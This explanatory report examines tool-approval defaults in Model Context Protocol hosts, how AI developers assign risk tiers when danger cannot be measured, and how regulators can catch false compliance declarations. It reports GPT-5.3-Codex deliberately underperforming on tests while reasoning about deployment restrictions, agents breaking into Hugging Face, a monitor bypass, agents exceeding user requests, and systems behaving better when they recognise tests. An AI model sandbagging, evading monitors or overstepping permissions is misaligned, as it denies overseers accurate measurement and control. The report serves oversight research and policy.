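*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source hosts. Twenty-five were applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were toolkits that developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does by default when an agent calls an ordinary tool. A second coding agent, from another company, repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

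| Default behaviour | Hosts |
|---|---|
| **Asks the user before ordinary calls** | 7 |
| **Uses the hints to decide whether to ask** | 1 |
| **Lets a language model judge the call** | 1 |
| **Has no approval step** | 32 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step are all 16 toolkits and 16 of the 25 applications. If the vendor had built the hiring agent with one of these toolkits, the agent could delete an applicant's file without asking a recruiter, unless the vendor had added an approval step. Twelve of the toolkits offer a way to add one.

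The hints had hardly any effect. In 39 of the 41 hosts, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the host either asked for approval anyway or never asked. The main exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which asks unless the hints mark a tool as safe.

This may help explain why so many developers leave the hints blank. Unlike the apple seller, a tool developer gains almost nothing from a "read-only" label, because most hosts run unlabelled tools anyway, without applying the specification's precautionary default.

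The pattern extends beyond the most popular programs. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used a language model to classify applications on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They could tell whether 1,714 of the applications had a step where a person must approve a call, and only 37.2% of those did. But 77.2% let users choose in advance which servers or tools to switch on, and only 20.0% had neither control.

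The best argument for the permissive default is that someone who installs a server has already chosen to trust it. According to the MCP project's post, most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust. Some developers also prefer to run autonomous agents in a sandbox, where mistakes can do less damage, because constant questions defeat the purpose of autonomy. The argument's weakness is that a user makes the choice once, before knowing what the agent will try to do.

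### How the researchers found destructive tools

A server can also request approval itself, by sending a question that the host shows to the user, so Yao and colleagues had to examine servers as well as hosts. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

1. They took 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, made up of the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random from the rest.
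2. A program searched the code and flagged 1,995 of 16,711 tools as possibly destructive, using clues such as "delete" in a tool's name. The researchers set aside 100 that they had used to develop the program.
3. They drew a sample of 366 flagged tools. Two language models from different companies classified each one separately, and a third settled their disagreements.
4. They kept the 269 tools that the models judged destructive, and weighted them to represent all the flagged destructive tools in the registry's eligible repositories.

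Two people then classified 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on how 58 of them handled approval. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. For the other five, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

The search program was a bigger problem. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. After correcting for this, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools run without any confirmation from the server, with a plausible range of 82% to 95%.

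Server and host developers often rely on each other to check destructive tool calls. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS skip its confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the hosts in the study do not gate these calls.

### Four defaults compared

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and worked out whether anyone would have to approve the call. Nobody would in 60.7% of the pairings. They then calculated how this share would change under other defaults:

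| Default for the 25 applications | Destructive tool runs without approval | Harmless tool makes the application ask | Destructive tool refuses to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current settings** | 60.7% | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| **Every application passes on the server's questions** | 56.7% | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| **Every application asks unless a tool is labelled safe** | 5.4% | 82.6% | 0.7% |
| **Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered its own question** | 0.0% | 32.5% | 71.0% |

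Passing on servers' questions barely helps, because few servers send any. The third row applies MCP's written default, accepting a "read-only" or "not destructive" label as true. This removes about nine-tenths of the unapproved pairings and requires no changes to the servers.

The last row applies precaution to the tools instead. No destructive tool would run without approval, but most would stop working because most applications cannot show the user a server's request for approval. Some tools would not run even after the user had approved the call in the application, because the server cannot detect that approval.

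The third default raises the rate of needless questions from 32.5% to 82.6%. These rates cover only harmless tools that the search program had flagged as suspicious, not harmless tools in general. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how many needless questions are acceptable to prevent one harmful action, since one deleted database may matter more than hundreds of needless clicks.

These percentages count pairings and don't measure use, so apart from the sampling weights, a tool that nobody calls counts as much as one that thousands of people use every day. The results also depend heavily on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source products, which the researchers classified from product documentation, lowers the current share from 60.7% to 47.5%. Adding the 16 toolkits instead raises it to 74.9%.

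### Destructive tools with a safe label

The remaining 5.4% are pairings in which the developer declared a destructive tool safe and the server does not ask for confirmation. A default for blank hints cannot catch these tools because their hints are filled in.

The 5.4% is probably too low. When the researchers add the destructive tools that the search program did not flag, some of which also carry safe labels, the share for all 41 hosts rises to at least 10.6%. It could be even higher, because they assumed that any tool the program failed to find at all had no hints and would therefore prompt a question.

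Some of these safe labels may be honest, or even correct. The models classified some reversible actions as destructive, and definitions of "destructive" differ. Under the official Model Context Protocol documentation, a tool is not destructive if it only adds things. The hiring agent's tool for emailing rejections adds a message and deletes nothing, so its developer could reasonably label it "not destructive", but Yao and colleagues would count it as destructive because it sends a message.

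A label can also become wrong after the developer fills it in. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers update a tool's description whenever they change its code, and that hosts check that the two match before an agent can use the tool.

Hosts could catch more of these tools by asking the user about every tool not labelled "read-only". That would cover the email tool, but the user would face more questions. A host could also follow the specification strictly and ignore safe labels from any server it has no reason to trust. It would then ask about nearly everything from an unfamiliar server, and the hints would save the user no time.

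### What an approval is worth

Yao and colleagues recorded whether a person has to approve a tool call, not whether the person reads the approval request, so the supermarket recruiter's bulk click would count as approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This suggests that many people don't read the requests carefully, but it isn't proof, because most requests are probably harmless.

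In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

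People without a software background did better in a different test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these extra actions. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

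How much the precautionary default would achieve depends heavily on how often reviewers refuse unwanted calls. Suppose agents attempt 100 unwanted destructive calls, spread evenly over Yao and colleagues' pairings. Asking for approval unless a tool is labelled safe would send about 55 more of them to a person. That would stop seven or eight more calls if people refused 13.6% of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, or 33 more if they refused 60%, as in Yan's. The two experiments are not directly comparable.

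The extra questions about harmless tools could also make reviewers less careful, and some users switch the questions off because there are so many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a routine-looking command that ran a whole script. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

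Asking less often does not guarantee better decisions, though. Some of Yan's participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later.

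Yan also tested whether a language model could label tools from their names and descriptions, which would remove the need for developers' hints. When a rule banned a category of action, the model missed 14% of the tools in that category. Asking the user whenever a label was uncertain cut this to 11% and raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence, so a precautionary default for uncertain labels could not catch them.

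Asking users more specific questions may help. Li, Khabra and colleagues point out in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) that "always allow" usually covers every later use of a tool. A user who allows file searches while looking for a price list also allows a later search of every private folder. Their software lets the user limit approval to one folder or one recipient, and prompts the user again only when the agent goes beyond that limit. In their own benchmark, it let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded what the user had approved.

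## How do AI developers classify their own models when they cannot measure the danger?

Leading AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and sort them into risk tiers under their own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have several times chosen the stricter tier, despite the extra cost, when tests couldn't show which one applied. But in February 2026 OpenAI assumed that a model lacked an ability it had no reliable way to measure, and a watchdog accused the company of breaking its own policy and a California law.

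These tiers apply to a model, not a whole deployment. They depend on what the model can do, which a company can't change by rewording a manual. But outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

### From test scores to a tier

The policies work in much the same way. The developer describes a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold, and tests each new model for signs of it. The developer's own staff and leaders then decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must apply stronger safeguards.

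OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, "High" and, above it, "Critical". A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

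In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter protections for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one that Anthropic had not yet determined to be far enough below it. This precautionary default resembles the American rule for new medical devices, except that Anthropic judged its own evidence.

Developers rely on indirect evidence, because nobody can safely test whether a novice could build a biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes some substitute tests. All the models OpenAI tested did worse than the median expert at correcting errors in laboratory protocols, but better on a set of virology problems.

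Models sometimes refuse to answer a test question, which leaves a gap in the results, like a blank on a form. OpenAI counts refusals as correct when it decides on a model's tier, so that a cautious model doesn't look incapable. On one biology test, an earlier model refused or held back on 30% of the questions.

Counting refusals this way doesn't help if a model gives a poor answer on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning included references to avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

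### Choosing the higher tier without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop people from using a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but that later models might. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed it, but applied the standard anyway and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

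The higher tier required software that checks requests and answers as they happen. Anthropic said the software added "only moderate" computing overhead and might block some legitimate questions. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The agent scored similarly to earlier models on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. This meant adding two layers of automated monitoring. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

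OpenAI has kept this precaution for more than a year. It applied the High label to GPT-5 in August 2025 and to the versions of GPT-5.6 that it released in August 2026.

The companies gave up fairly little in both decisions, because they could still sell their products. The decisions show that developers will accept extra safeguards without proof of danger, but not that a developer would do the same if the higher tier kept a model off the market.

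### Two defaults for one model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to get the label and the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI considered passing those tests necessary but not sufficient for the High label. In simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor. But it solved none of the challenges in one of the tests run by the security company Irregular.

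Because of the label, people who often use the model's riskier hacking abilities have to verify their identity, and an automated monitor checks conversations about cybersecurity. On deliberately difficult examples, only about a quarter of the responses the monitor flagged were risky enough to justify a flag. The monitor also missed some attacks. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way around it that worked on 78% of the test cases with up to 200 tries.

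OpenAI took the opposite approach to long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for long periods:

| | Hacking ability | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | The model passed every test, but the tests could not prove that it was High | OpenAI had no robust test, and substitute tests did not show the ability |
| **OpenAI's assumption** | The model may have it | The model lacks it |
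| **Default** | Precautionary | Permissive |
| **Result** | Safeguards against hackers who misuse the model | No duty to add safeguards against the model itself |

The last row matters because a model that is good at hacking could, in principle, sabotage research inside the company or copy itself to an outside computer. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model but reviewed the activity only afterwards, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against such risks. Its defence therefore depended on whether its framework required these safeguards.

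### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the case made by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for any model with High hacking ability. It added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an older and weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

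OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

OpenAI may well have intended its framework to work this way, but it explained that reading in the same document that announced the model, after deciding on the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous.

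The evidence on autonomy was also mixed. OpenAI reported that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. These findings don't prove that the model could have sabotaged research undetected, but they make it harder to treat the lack of a good test as reassuring.

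The dispute had legal consequences because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it bans misleading statements about compliance. It covers risks of catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case.

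SB 53 makes a company's own policy binding, but the company still writes the policy and classifies its models. If the company can also decide what unclear wording in the policy means, a regulator will struggle to prove a breach.

The accusation has not led to any publicly known ruling. In February the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Midas Project raised the matter again and argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. Those models were newer, so the break-in doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

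In November the state sued OpenAI over that attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A court may now have to examine that allegation, though for different events.

### When the higher tier means stopping

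After the July attack, several safety experts told Nolan that OpenAI's newest models appeared to be Critical, which would have required the company to pause development. OpenAI didn't say directly whether they were, but said it was reviewing the incident.

The definition of Critical requires, among other things, that a model find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the July attack were serious enough. The same kind of uncertainty had led OpenAI to choose High for GPT-5.3-Codex, but choosing Critical would have been far more burdensome.

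Anthropic has faced this pressure too. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. The change reduces the motive to under-classify a model, but a high classification no longer forces the company to pause development.

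Anthropic had also written a separate, less detailed document to comply with SB 53. According to Gallagher, the document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic can change.

Other developers have interpreted their thresholds in their own favor. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Google promised to run new evaluations whenever an update made a model much more capable. In February 2026 it released an update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for an earlier model. Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones.

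These examples come from a critic of the companies, who had reason to choose the worst cases. They are still useful because they show two ways of avoiding the stricter rule. xAI relied on the model's purpose, and Google relied on an older classification.

### A number just below two

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if Anthropic observes or expects its own research progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

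In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

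METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

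The public statement may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the decision was. If there was a 40% chance that the true factor was above two, treating the threshold as crossed would have been the better choice as long as missing a real crossing was more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

METR also investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa report a wide range of estimates:

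| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| **Judgement of most METR staff on the project** | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| **Main analysis of test scores** | 1.9 times |
| **Other assumptions about how hard the tests are** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **Models from other developers included** | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A company that relied on such estimates could badly misjudge its overall progress.

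A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when reasonable methods give answers on both sides of it. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with its fastest sustained rate of progress, but its progress was relatively slow for part of the earlier period, which may have made the later increase look larger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the tests are becoming less useful.

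METR published its findings on 5 November. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than observations of current models. The policy allows this precautionary step, which didn't require Anthropic to concede that its July models had already met the threshold. But outsiders will find a forecast even harder to check than a measurement.

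### What outside reviewers can see

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic said that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed without later evidence about the model. One small fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a permissive default that remained until an outsider looked at the data.

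According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in the company's automated filters that nobody had noticed for eleven months and that an outside reviewer might never have found.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim of low risk in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A low rating based mainly on limited ability could become wrong as soon as a more capable model arrives.

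The public could not have reached some of these conclusions alone. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which limited their review. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

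METR had much better access for its November assessment. Over 11 weeks, it saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could say when a removal affected its findings. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

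That is a plausible reason to keep research methods secret, and Anthropic did let METR publish conclusions that contradicted its own report. But readers can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A regulator with the legal power to see the same evidence could check the classification without publishing the details.

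## How can false declarations be caught or made unprofitable?

A regulator can make false declarations unprofitable by catching enough of them and penalizing each one heavily. If the penalty is large, the regulator may need to catch only about 3% of lies. This deters companies that lie and have money to lose, but it does little about honest mistakes.

It also matters who hires the checkers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own outside auditors, who often cleared factories that broke pollution limits. False reports fell by 80% under a system in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors and some of the auditors' work was rechecked.

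### When a lie doesn't pay

Suppose a false label saves the vendor of the hiring agent an amount V. If the regulator catches the lie, the vendor loses that saving and also loses L, which includes the fine and any lost business. If p is the probability that the regulator catches the lie, the vendor gains V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Lying doesn't pay when p × L is at least (1 − p) × V, which rearranges to:

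p ≥ V / (V + L)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that audit one another's claims. The formula is this simple only if a true answer costs as much to prepare as a false one. A vendor that would have to spend €5,000 studying its usage logs to answer truthfully saves that money by inventing an answer, so V should include the €5,000.

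| Loss when the regulator catches the lie (L) | p needed if the lie saves €30,000 | p needed if the lie saves €216,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **€1 million** | 2.9% | 18% |
| **€600,000** | 4.8% | 26% |
| **€200,000** | 13% | 52% |
| **€100,000** | 23% | 68% |

The second and third rows use the AI Act's maximum fines for a vendor with €20 million in turnover. The last column uses the lower estimate in appliedAI's study of startups for what a company with 50 employees would spend in its first year of complying with the Act. At that cost, even the maximum fine for a misleading answer deters the vendor only if the regulator catches more than half of all lies.

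The regulator also has to check a larger share of declarations than p, because some checks miss the lie. If a check catches a lie half the time, a regulator that needs p to be 23% has to check 46% of declarations.

### Honest mistakes and firms that can't pay

The formula assumes that the vendor knows its answer is false. A vendor that sincerely believes recruiters read every file isn't deciding whether to lie, so a bigger fine won't change what it declares. It might check more carefully if the regulator also fined careless errors. Suppose the vendor sees a 20% chance that its answer is wrong, a 5% chance that the regulator would notice the error, and a loss of €100,000 if the regulator did. Its expected loss is €1,000, so it could sensibly spend up to that much on reading its logs.

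A company also can't lose more than it has. If a startup with only €10,000 saves €30,000 by lying, the regulator would have to catch 75% of such lies to make lying unprofitable. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) caps penalties in its model of audits for this reason. Taking the product off the market may deter such a firm more than a fine, because the firm also loses its future income.

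Inspectors sometimes accuse honest companies. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, once the harm of these false accusations is counted, society does better with more checks and milder penalties. An institution that doesn't bear this harm would prefer to save money by checking rarely and setting enormous penalties, since a liar cares only about the expected loss.

### Who pays the auditor?

Outside auditors can raise p only if they report what they find. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical degrees and could lose their certification over inaccurate reports, and the regulator could close a plant that broke the limits.

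Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements as a result. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had a new one with four changes:

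- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the full cost of the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

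The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. The new system also did little about plants that failed to submit an audit. In each year and each group, between 26% and 36% of plants submitted none, and many of them went unpunished.

Another report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), covers a separate test of government inspections. The regulator raised its visits to some plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and cited those plants for more than twice as many violations. But expensive penalties such as closures didn't rise significantly, and a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. In the formula, p rose, but L may have stayed too small to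 change most plants' behavior.

The researchers also reject the opposite approach of rare checks with huge penalties. The law limits the penalties a regulator can impose. Fewer checks also mean fewer checkers to bribe and more to gain from bribing each one. The researchers' own rechecks cost about $180 per plant a year.

Makers of medical devices in the EU also pay the notified bodies that assess them. For AI agents, a regulator could collect the fees itself, assign assessors at random and recheck a fifth of their work. Rechecking would be harder than it was in Gujarat. Engineers there could repeat a reading with the same equipment, but assessors have no standard instrument for measuring human oversight.

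### Declaring where a system will be used

A regulator can also charge a company for the gap between what it declared and what happened, without proving that anyone lied. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates this for companies that declare the mix of situations their systems will face. An auditor draws 400 test cases from the declared mix and certifies the system if it fails no more than 11 of them, which is good evidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

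A vendor can cheat by declaring that its agent will mostly handle easy situations. Suppose the hiring agent wrongly scores 2% of CVs for shop jobs and 10% of CVs for technical jobs, and that customers use it equally for both. Its true failure rate is 6%, so it would almost certainly fail the audit. If the vendor declares that 90% of the CVs will be for shop jobs, the failure rate in the audit falls to 2.8%, and the agent has a slightly better than even chance of passing.

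deVadoss's penalty relies on someone who can see the real traffic, such as a cloud platform or an app store. For each situation, the regulator squares the difference between the declared and actual shares, adds up the squares and multiplies the total by a penalty weight. (The full formula also includes a constant that the company can't affect.) In the example, both shares are wrong by 0.4, so the total is 0.32. If certification is worth 1 to the vendor and the weight is 1, the lie costs 0.32 but gains about 0.55 in expected value, so it still pays. With a weight of 10, it costs 3.2.

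The simulation had 500 invented worlds, each with eight situations, and the company always made the most profitable declaration available:

| Penalty weight | Worlds with a truthful declaration | Rate of unsupported certification |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.4% | 0.457 |
| **1** | 38.0% | 0.342 |
| **2** | 62.2% | 0.150 |
| **5** | 81.8% | 0.012 |
| **10** | 87.6% | 0.0021 |

The last column is the average probability that the auditor certifies the system in the 421 worlds where its true failure rate is too high. Truthful declarations would still give a rate of about 0.002, because a bad system occasionally passes the test by chance. A weight of 10 therefore removes almost all the harm from false declarations, although companies in about an eighth of the worlds still exaggerate slightly. A larger penalty generally won't stop this completely, because halving an exaggeration roughly halves the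 gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough exaggeration still leaves the company better off.

These results come entirely from invented data, and they assume that the vendor knows its real traffic and failure rates in advance and can pay the penalty. An honest vendor that misjudged how customers would use its product would pay the same penalty as one that lied. That gives vendors a good reason to find out how customers use their products, but it could be harsh on a small vendor that had no way of knowing.

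An audit can also mislead if the system behaves better when it recognises a test. deVadoss simulated a system that failed 60% less often on the cases it recognised. If its true failure rate was 6% and it recognised every test case, the chance of wrongly certifying it rose from 0.2% to 74%. He proposes that auditors choose cases at random from real traffic and keep the list secret until afterwards, so the system can't tell which cases count. Someone independent would then have to judge the results.

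### Which declarations to check

A regulator can save effort by checking most often the claims that would save a liar the most money. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how often to audit each type of claim when some people lie to get a larger payment. Applied to risk tiers, this approach means not auditing high-tier declarations, since nobody saves money by falsely claiming to be high-risk. Suppose a high-risk company saves €10,000 by claiming the middle tier and €30,000 by claiming the low one, and that L is €100,000. To make lying unprofitable, the regulator then needs to catch about 9% of false middle-tier claims and 23% of false low-tier claims.

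Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, adjusting these rates after seeing the declarations does not help. The regulator can therefore announce the rates in advance, but it should keep secret which companies it will check and when. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports every period and knows the audit dates. It tells the truth on those dates and exaggerates on the others, so the auditor never notices. A secret random schedule prevents the company from timing its exaggerations this way.

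Small samples can also make a false declaration harder to detect. Suppose the hiring vendor reports that recruiters change 30% of the agent's rankings when the true share is 25%. Under Burnat and Davidson's formula, an auditor would allow a difference of about nine points if the report covered 100 rankings, but only about three points if it covered 1,000. The five-point overstatement would be caught only with the larger sample. The regulator should set a minimum sample size, or a dishonest vendor will choose a small one.

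More checking helps only until lying costs more than honest improvement. After that, extra checks mainly add false accusations. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can earn a qualification at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the qualification. The best policy usually leaves some liars undeterred, because deterring the last few isn't worth the cost.

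### When a checklist lets providers through

A regulator cannot perfectly enforce some rules, whatever checks it chooses. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that sees only a system's test results. Providers pay to enter the market and expect to earn the money back only if their systems comply, so providers that know they would fail stay away. Singh and colleagues prove that this can keep out every non-compliant provider without deterring any compliant ones only if every random mixture of non-compliant behaviours also counts as non-compliant.

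Suppose a rule requires the hiring agent to score at least 80% of men's CVs and 80% of women's CVs correctly. The vendor has one version that gets 95% right for men and 70% for women, and another that gets 70% right for men and 95% for women. Each version breaks the rule on its own. But if the vendor picks one of the two at random for each CV, it gets 82.5% right on average for both groups and passes, without improving either version.

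The regulator could ban every result that such mixing might produce, but that would exclude an honest vendor whose single version gets 82.5% right for both groups. Checklists with several criteria usually have this problem, while a single limit on the overall failure rate avoids it. An inspector who could read the vendor's code would also see the two versions.

### Checking the agent itself

Each technical check covers only some of the attributes that determine a tier:

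| Check | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading code and configuration** | Autonomy settings, built-in tools, isolation | Customers' later changes, and whether reviewers read anything |
| **Running a tool and watching it** | The tool's real effects, such as undeclared internet use | Effects that don't occur during the test |
| **Usage logs** | Autonomy and human oversight in practice | Reviews that happen outside the logged system |
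| **Permissions that the platform enforces** | Tools, access to data, some irreversible actions | Harmful use of permitted actions |

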